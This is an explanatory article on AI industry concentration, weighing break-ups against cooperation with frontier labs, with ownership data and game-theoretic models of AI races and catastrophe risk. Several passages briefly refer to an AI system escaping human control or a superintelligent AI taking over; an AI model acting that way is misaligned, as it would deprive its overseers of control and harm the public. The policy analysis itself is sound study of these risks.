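# Big technology companies and AI risk: break them up or work with them?

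## The two positions and the companies they concern

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people who worry about the dangers of those systems disagree about what governments should do about the companies. One side holds that the dominance of a few firms is a cause of AI risk, and that governments should restrain the firms or break them up. The other holds that only large, well-funded firms can manage the risk, and that governments should work with them. Many people hold views between these two.

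Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word "risk". AI safety researchers mostly mean the use of AI in cyberattacks or weapons, or the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Critics of corporate power more often mean high prices, surveillance and political influence, or the breakdown of a supplier on which whole industries depend. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, described extinction in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023) as a distant and improbable danger that the companies use to distract policymakers. Senator Bernie Sanders, who told Axios (2025) that the government should break up OpenAI, fears both kinds of harm, from lost jobs to a superintelligent AI that takes over.

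Big technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, dominate large digital markets and also build or fund advanced AI. Frontier labs develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent frontier labs. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is a frontier lab owned by Google.

### Who makes what

In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer supplies the next.

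The chip layer is the most concentrated. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that chip factories need. TSMC of Taiwan dominates manufacturing and Nvidia dominates design, though Amazon and Google also have their own chips, which they rent to Anthropic and others. In the cloud layer, Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the data centres where other companies train and run their models.

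Sitaraman, writing in early 2025, found the model layer more competitive, with OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic in the lead. By 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Many more firms make applications, the products that people use, but the model builders have started selling applications too, so they compete with their own customers.

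Google works in all four layers and has a reach that an independent lab lacks. OpenAI had to attract its users, whereas Google, according to the competition-policy site ProMarket, put AI summaries at the top of its existing search results. By May 2026, more than 43% of Google searches returned one.

Competing at the frontier of AI is expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing listed $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. Critics of the large firms say such costs keep challengers out, while defenders say they are why no smaller company could do the work.

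Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. US antitrust agencies measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A market split equally among three firms scores 3 × 33.33², or about 3,333. The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

### Who owns whom

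The independent labs have taken much of their money from the big technology companies. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that it could in principle convert into more shares, up to 23.6% of the company. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft bought in alongside the share sale, with Nvidia investing $10 billion.

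Microsoft is OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, with about 27% on 31 March 2026, a figure that om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) takes from Microsoft's quarterly report. In February, OpenAI announced new investment from Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) and the Japanese investor SoftBank ($30 billion) in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon had paid in full by the end of July and held roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

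| Investor | In OpenAI | In Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% | part of a $26 billion placement, November 2026 |
| Amazon | about 5% | 14.6% |
| Google | – | 13.4% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion, announced February 2026 | $10 billion, November 2026 |

These stakes bring little formal power. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and the company's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) explains that a nonprofit foundation with a 26% stake in OpenAI appoints its board, while Microsoft, which owns slightly more, does not. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler suspects that the investors avoid controlling stakes only because these would alarm regulators. He sees the stakes as hedges in case the investors' own models fail.

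Contracts probably matter more than shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales of Claude through the marketplaces of the three big clouds brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first, and might learn things from the partnership that help them compete. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter that ended in September, as Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

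Critics often treat platform firms and independent labs as one bloc, and the money involved gives them some reason to. OpenAI rejects the description. When Sanders called for its break-up, its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois answered that OpenAI competes in a field long shaped by a few large companies with "deep resources and structural advantages". That argument was harder to make by late 2026, when the independent labs were no longer small. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI's reported valuation had reached $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The labs still differ from the platform firms because they have no older monopoly to draw on, and they buy computing power and part of their distribution from firms that sell rival models. A law that separated clouds from models would therefore affect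 Google directly, but OpenAI and Anthropic only through their suppliers and shareholders.

### Two ways to split a company

People who say "break them up" can mean very different things. A horizontal break-up splits a firm into several that compete in the same market. A court might, for example, divide OpenAI into two companies, each with a copy of its models and half of its staff and computing power. This would add one frontier lab. In the imaginary market of three equal firms, splitting one in half lowers the concentration index from about 3,333 to about 2,778.

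Vertical separation instead separates a company's businesses at different stages of the supply chain. If Google had to sell its cloud business but kept Gemini, there would be as many cloud providers and frontier labs as before, and the index would not change in either market. Incentives would change, because the cloud's new owner would have no reason to give Gemini better service than Claude. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several measures of this type, including bans on cloud companies operating in the market for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build) and on chip designers investing in AI developers. Some of these measures could reduce the number of rivals. If Google had to leave the model market and found no buyer for Gemini, one of three leading developers would disappear.

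Another difficulty is that cloud companies and chip makers have paid for much of the labs' growth, so a ban on their investments would take away a main source of funds. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* argues against relying on antitrust alone, because a society that wants independent AI firms has to think about who will finance them. Anthropic's share sale, which raised $81.3 billion, suggests that the stock market can supply some of that money, though with new pressure for profit.

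The number of rivals matters because of race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to cut safety or move faster because rivals might get ahead. Anthropic's filing is a clear example. After a close reading, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will not unilaterally undertake pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. He also found that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless it gets AI to improve itself. If competitors cause this pressure, a horizontal break-up could make it worse, while the sale of a cloud business might leave it largely unchanged.

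The opposite worry is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In a well-known 2023 argument reported by Axios, Tim Wu, a former antitrust adviser in the Biden administration, said that the strictest AI rules would leave only Google, Microsoft, Apple and their closest partners able to compete, and that those same firms had been the loudest in asking for rules. This is grounds for suspicion but not proof of capture, since a company can want a rule both because it is sensible and because it hurts competitors.

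### Four positions

Sanders and the AI Now Institute both favour break-up, but with different targets. Sanders answered "I do" when asked whether the government should break up OpenAI, and added that the problem goes deeper, but he offered no plan for how to divide the company. AI Now has a more developed programme, which concentrates on vertical separation. Von Thun makes the best short case for their side. He argues that rules on the use of AI will fail as long as the companies they govern have the power to evade or distort them, and that such rules may make things worse by driving out smaller firms. A structural remedy would target the companies' power directly.

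Ramzanali and Wheeler would rather restrain the firms with advance rules, which apply before anyone has proved harm in court. Their central rule is that a model provider may not use price, speed or quality of service to hold back the companies that build on its model. This follows an old idea in American law, which required railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on fair terms. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that US antitrust law is unlikely to reach a model provider that favours its own applications, which is the reason for not waiting on antitrust. The economist Cristina Caffarra, in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (2024), sees some use in such rules but doubts that governments can write and apply them in time. Such rules also do little about dangerous models, because a lab could treat every customer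 equally and still release a system too early.

Supporters of cooperation under binding oversight accept that a few large developers will do most of the development, and want the law to set the terms. They argue that safety work needs the people and computers that the labs already have, and that outsiders need the authority to check the results and stop a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something similar in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to take the licence away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved towards this position in 2026 with an essay in favour of slowing development of the most advanced models, as PBS News reported in *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises but wants any further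 measures to apply across the industry. Rivals that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, which is why there are calls for an antitrust exemption. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) that he wanted America to be a giant in AI and did not want its companies to collude.

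Companies find it easiest to voice the stewardship position, which trusts leading firms to manage AI risk themselves, alone or in partnership with government. Amodei made the case on the day of Anthropic's market debut, when he said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, as NPR reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In Caffarra's somewhat mocking paraphrase, executives of the platform firms argue more bluntly that the technology takes money, chips and data on a huge scale, that only they have these, and that whoever obstructs them hands the lead to China. She had yet to hear a credible version of this argument. Even if it is correct, it shows only that these firms can build advanced AI, and stewardship also requires them to hold a product back when doing so costs them money.

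Few people hold only one of the two positions. Von Thun would combine merger control and conduct rules with separating cloud computing from AI models, and he expects AI safety regulation to work better once the firms are weaker. Sitaraman wants structural separation, equal-access rules and publicly owned cloud computing. Amodei asks for trust in his own company and limits on the whole industry. On the day OpenAI announced that it had filed for a share sale, Altman wrote that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Critics of OpenAI could agree with that statement but would disagree with Altman about whether OpenAI is one of those companies.

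### From platform antitrust to AI

The debate is older than the present AI companies. In the 2010s, search engines, app stores and social networks each came under the control of one or two firms. Caffarra writes that antitrust agencies still carry "collective guilt" for allowing this, in part by letting these firms buy young competitors. Barnett (2026) treats generative AI as the latest stage in this history, following US federal lawsuits against platforms such as Google and Meta, and record fines in Europe.

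After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments first sought promises from AI companies. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public voluntary commitments to the White House, which were not legally binding. They promised to have their systems tested by people inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-made content. Supporters of cooperation saw this as a quick start while legislation lagged. Three months later, Von Thun wrote that such commitments had no real force and were a clear case of corporate capture.

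By then competition was on the agenda as well as safety. In September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Amazon's cloud and chips. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn, a group of investors and companies objected that its reporting requirements would burden small developers. Meta was among them, so the largest firms did not all agree about regulation. In early 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, then under Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, announced another inquiry in January 2026, into deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, urged the agencies to review such deals as mergers,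 citing Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq.

The four positions depend on three questions of fact. The first is whether concentration raises AI risk, because a few people gain too much power and face too little scrutiny, or lowers it, because fewer developers race each other. The second is whether these firms act responsibly when doing so is expensive. The third is whether either policy would work. A court or regulator would need to be able to divide or restrain an AI company without adding to the danger, and a government that chose to work with the companies would need to be able to hold them to their promises.

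## What models of an AI race say about the number of firms

Whether a break-up would make AI more dangerous depends partly on whether more developers would race harder. Nobody can test this on real companies, so economists and AI researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They imagine a few firms deciding how fast or how carefully to build AI, then look for an equilibrium, a set of decisions in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. In most of their models, more competitors mean more danger. The size of the increase depends on numbers that nobody has measured, and in several models the number of firms matters less than how much the winner stands to gain.

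### Winning by cutting corners

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster and every team ends up with nothing. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the race ends before they finish.

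A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success no better than a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en. When μ and e are both 1, that probability is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four. Extra teams increase the risk because they lower each team's chance of winning, and a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness.

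The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on this by studying a contract in which developers promise in advance to give away a large part of enormous profits, so that losing the race is less bad for them. If the winner gives away half, and firms regard the gift as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by about 38% while the number of firms stays the same.

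In Armstrong's model, the race is more dangerous when every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, so a leader with a narrow margin takes large risks. With μ and e at 1, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster for two teams from 50% to 67%, the same increase that adding a third team would cause.

More teams make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% if μ is 5. This exception is of limited use because it applies to races that were already fairly safe.

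Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure that the people in each new team did not remember the other's capabilities. A court that split OpenAI in two could hardly ensure that, since the staff of both halves would have worked together until the split.

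*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar result by simulating a population of developers who copy the most successful behaviour. A developer who ignores safety works v times as fast as a careful one, but runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the prize can be won soon, all developers would be better off if everyone were careful, provided that p is above 1 − 1/v. But careful behaviour spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). For developers who gain 50% in speed, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers come to ignore safety and all end up worse off. More competitors widen this range, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will ignore safety and win. Outside the range, rules against risk-taking have no effect or reduce welfare, though welfare here means the developers' average gains and excludes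 harm to the public.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong's and Han's models, each added team brings its own abilities. A break-up adds a competitor but no staff or computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to that case. It models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

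The model also has a critical number of firms, beyond which a firm can no longer expect to benefit from achieving AGI. The expected value is then negative, but firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why executives warn the public about AI while spending billions to build it. It also gives a more charitable explanation than regulatory capture for their calls for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

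Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AI safer, because developers can do more safety work while also progressing faster. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of a break-up. A cautious government project could also make the race safer if private firms responded by becoming more cautious, so even in this model the effect of a new entrant depends on the entrant's goals.

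### How long a lab is willing to wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to make the later, more dangerous models safe. The model treats the risk of losing control of AI as a hazard, a monthly rate of catastrophe that adds up over the period. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all the labs.

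A lab that considers waiting another month has to compare the cost of the month with the hazard it removes. In Gan's model the lab waits only if a month's delay would cut the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of receiving the same money a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
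- π is the part of the industry's final value that takes the form of a prize for the winner, and has nothing to do with circles. If the prize is worth Π and every lab is worth B whether or not it wins, then π = Π/(Π + NB). Gan assumes that Π is three times B, so π = 3/(3 + N).

The formula follows from what one lab gains and loses by waiting a month. Each lab produces 1/N of the industry's hazard, so if a month's delay by all of them would remove an amount V, a month's delay by one lab removes only V/N. By waiting, the lab loses r to discounting. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N in expected winnings, because each of its N − 1 rivals gets a slightly better chance at the prize. Waiting is worthwhile if V/N is at least the sum of these losses, and multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

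For three labs, discounting and the neglected hazard add up to 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, for a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. A rule that set the same research share for every lab would remove most of this hurdle, leaving only r, because no lab would lose ground by waiting and the labs together would count all of the hazard.

| | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
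|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | – | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while going from three to four raises it by only 6. The second change is smaller because four labs already put all their computing power into research except the 5% that Gan reserves for safety, so a fifth lab would change nothing.

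These results depend on how Gan counts the hazard. In the main version, with N labs, each carries 1/N of the hazard, so four labs moving at a given speed are no more dangerous than three. If every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, because each lab no longer ignores a growing part of the danger it creates. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

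### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% for three labs is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, and then chose the value of κ that made this an equilibrium. The other figures in the table follow from these inputs, and Gan describes them as a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk.

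The race matters less if the assumed risk is lower. If three labs at full speed run a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle for three racing labs is then 1.7% a month. The main reason for racing also changes. At a 75% risk, removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is the first change, and 39% if labs already take into account all of the hazard they create, for an average of 65%. At a 25% risk, the average falls to 44%, so neglect of the shared danger becomes the larger cause.

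If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the race. That is awkward because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan replies that most such estimates are about the future in general, and that a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous. The fit also fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months.

The comparisons between policies are probably more useful than the levels. All of the following start from three labs and a 75% risk.

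| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One lab slows to the common-rule speed, and the others respond | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| One lab disappears | 53% |
| A head start counts for half as much | 49% |
| A common rule delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months | 47% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 12% |
| A common rule sets the best speed for the labs as a group | 6% |

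Removing a competitor helps about as much as a fivefold increase in safety spending, and slightly less than making head starts half as valuable. No change of this size helps nearly as much as the full common rule. But the full rule lengthens the takeoff by more than four years, and Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months throughout the takeoff, which would increase it almost 3,000-fold. Investors seem unlikely to pay for this while the labs held back their research. A one-year delay is easier to imagine, but it leaves the risk at 47%.

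The lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of what a common rule at the same speed would achieve. Its two rivals respond by cutting their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, but this is not enough. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that makes a believable commitment to safety can also expect its rivals to slow down. Gan finds that this depends on the prize and the number of labs, N. In an even race, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but with four it must be more than eight times B, and a smaller prize gives rivals a reason to speed up. These results count against both a horizontal break-up and the stewardship position, since the good intentions of one company do much less than a rule for all.

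Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from being early. Audits might persuade labs to do more safety work, but labs that spent 25% of their computing power on safety would also raise their research from 50% to 75%, which would undo part of the benefit. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

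### When two firms slow down without a government

In Gan's model, each lab picks a speed and keeps to it. Real companies watch one another and react, and fear of a rival's reaction can slow a race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow with the firm's lead over safety knowledge.

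A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's AI improves. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a single number that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the edge of safety:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Either firm could race on its own and do better than under permanent pacing, whatever the other did.
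- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain from a brief pause.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the limits, so the firms could either race or pace, and both would earn more by pacing. But if the leader expects its rival to race no matter what, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by waiting for the rival to catch up and then resuming the race, and 0.3448 by never waiting. It therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5%. Anything that changed the firms' expectations of each other could lead them to pace instead.

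Faster safety research makes cooperation easier, because firms have less to gain from racing when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can. If g rises to 0.9 in this example, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to make the firms hold back. But the firms consider only their own profits, so a hazard too low to stop them may still be far higher than the public would accept.

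Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay L between building a model and making it public. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. When the effective hazard is between the lower and upper limits, pacing survives only if L is short enough. Above the upper limit pacing survives any delay, and below the lower limit it never starts. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as those from the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

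This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals made things worse. The results differ because of timing. Teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can use the information only to cut their margin of safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond when a rival speeds up, and information makes the threat of a response believable.

This model has only two firms, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if a third joined. More firms would probably be harder to monitor, and one firm that expected the others to race might be enough to restart the race. That is a guess, though a common one in the study of cartels, where economists have long found that small groups keep agreements more easily than large ones.

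### Where openness and competition help

One remedy in Gan's model requires no limit on any lab's speed. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, all of them would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and there would be no contest for the prize. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so its effect on the shared danger would be in proportion to its effect on everyone's arrival date. The hurdle falls from Nr + κ(N − 1)π to r, as it does under a common rule. This holds for any number of labs, so a break-up would no longer make the race faster.

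Actual releases of open models are far from this. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and research that it never publishes brings the contest back. Gan also doesn't consider that foreign competitors would read the findings. The model is about loss of control, so it doesn't count the help that published methods might give someone trying to build a weapon. The result therefore supports the claim that secret leads drive the race more strongly than it supports releasing everything.

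Competition can also increase safety spending directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a market where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then loses reputation or is fined. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money on training that makes mistakes rarer.

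In this market, competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from other agencies. The industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer moves between agencies, but the competition makes the product safer. The provider has a weaker incentive to spend on safety. Its training benefits all its customers, but it has to bargain over fees with each one and cannot collect the full value, so it may spend too little.

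Even here, adding firms can reduce total investment in safety when there are only a few, because each new rival lowers the other firms' profits and their return on safety spending. Once there are many buyers, the provider gains more from its own safety work, and total investment rises again. A legal minimum standard would also raise investment, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

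Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, which explains most of its disagreement with the race models. In both kinds of model, firms take business from each other. In Gan's race they do it by being early, and the danger falls on everybody. In Tsoy's market the firm whose chatbot fails bears the consequences, so firms can win customers by being safe. Competition among AI companies may therefore improve the everyday reliability that customers notice and pay for, while weakening precautions against a disaster that no customer can observe in advance.

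### People playing the race

All of these results concern hypothetical firms that calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han had pairs of people play the developers. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately.

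*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the game for language models, gives the rest of the rules. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on it has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front wins a prize of 100, while each round pays only 0.6 to 2.4. But the winner may then lose everything, and the probability of this rises with the share of unsafe choices. For a player who always chooses unsafe development, it is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser doesn't face this risk and keeps the payments from the rounds.

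The planned comparison showed no clear difference in behaviour between the 60% and 90% versions, even though the second is much more dangerous. The course of the race seemed to matter more. Players' choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on whether they were ahead or behind, and those who fell behind took more risks. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to keep making unsafe choices. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation.

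If companies behave like this, a break-up could have a drawback that is not in the equilibrium models. Each half of a divided company would start behind its undivided competitors, and a company that is behind may be the most tempted to cut corners. However, the behavior of people playing for small payments in a laboratory is weak evidence about the boards of trillion-dollar firms. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, while a catastrophe would hit everyone. And since people played in pairs, the experiment did not test the effect of adding competitors.

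Pham and colleagues varied the number of players, using language models in place of people. In races with three to five players, adding players had no consistent effect, and the pattern differed between language models. Some of the models could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the state of the race, so their choices are a poor guide to what companies would do.

### What this means for break-ups

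The race models are most relevant to a horizontal break-up, and they count against it. Adding a competitor usually makes the race faster and more dangerous, whether the newcomer brings its own resources or takes a share of the existing ones. In Gan's main case, going from three labs to four does modest harm, because three labs are already racing hard. Someone who wanted to break up a frontier lab for other reasons could accept this harm or try to prevent it with a common rule on speed.

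The same reasoning ultimately supports a monopoly, since with N = 1 Gan's hurdle becomes r, the same as under a common rule. Few people would welcome a monopoly, and the models leave out the main reasons why, such as the power a single company would hold and the damage if it failed. A common rule would achieve the same speed while keeping several labs, so the models support cooperation under binding oversight more than either break-up or stewardship. They offer little support for the claim that large firms are more responsible, because the labs in them differ only in luck or in how far along they are. Most of the models also leave out foreign developers, who would not be bound by an American rule or broken up by an American court.

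Vertical separation usually leaves the number of firms, N, unchanged, so any effect would have to come through the other terms. Separating models from distribution might help by reducing κ, because a head start is worth more to a company that can put its new model in front of billions of search users. Banning investments in rival developers might do harm. Google's stake in Anthropic means it loses a little less if Anthropic wins, which amounts to lower enmity in Armstrong's model, and a ban would raise enmity again. Nobody has estimated the size of either effect. Tsoy's model is the only one of these that includes a supply chain, but its AI provider sells no applications of its own, so the model cannot be used to predict what would happen if the law stopped a provider from competing with its customers.

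## Arguments for and against leaving AI in few hands

Besides speed, most people who argue about break-ups consider what a company could do with a monopoly, how much would stop working if its systems failed, and whether inspectors could watch five companies as effectively as one. Their arguments rest on seven premises.

Against leaving AI in few hands:

- High fixed costs keep the market concentrated.
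- Concentration gives a few people power that nobody can check.
- Reliance on the same models and clouds creates single points of failure.
- Monopoly profits pay for faster growth in capabilities.

For leaving AI in few hands:

- A few firms are easier to inspect and bind.
- Only large firms can pay for strong security and safety research.
- A break-up would favour less careful rivals, or China.

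A person could accept all seven, so much depends on how strong each one is.

### High fixed costs

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives economic reasons to expect few developers. Training a leading model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as more people use the model. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 10 million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, and one with 100 million only $100. A single developer could serve the whole market at the lowest cost, because a second would spend the same money again to build much the same thing. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. Late entrants also have to compete for chips, data and engineers that the leaders already have.

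A large enough market can still support several developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, notes that a second project can cover its costs if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. By the same reasoning, five equal developers need total revenue of more than five times that cost, so how many survive depends on whether revenue or training costs grow faster. Costs were growing very fast in 2023, when Vipra and Korinek cited a projection that the computing for one model would cost more than the annual output of the US economy by 2036. No company could pay that, so costs cannot keep growing at that rate.

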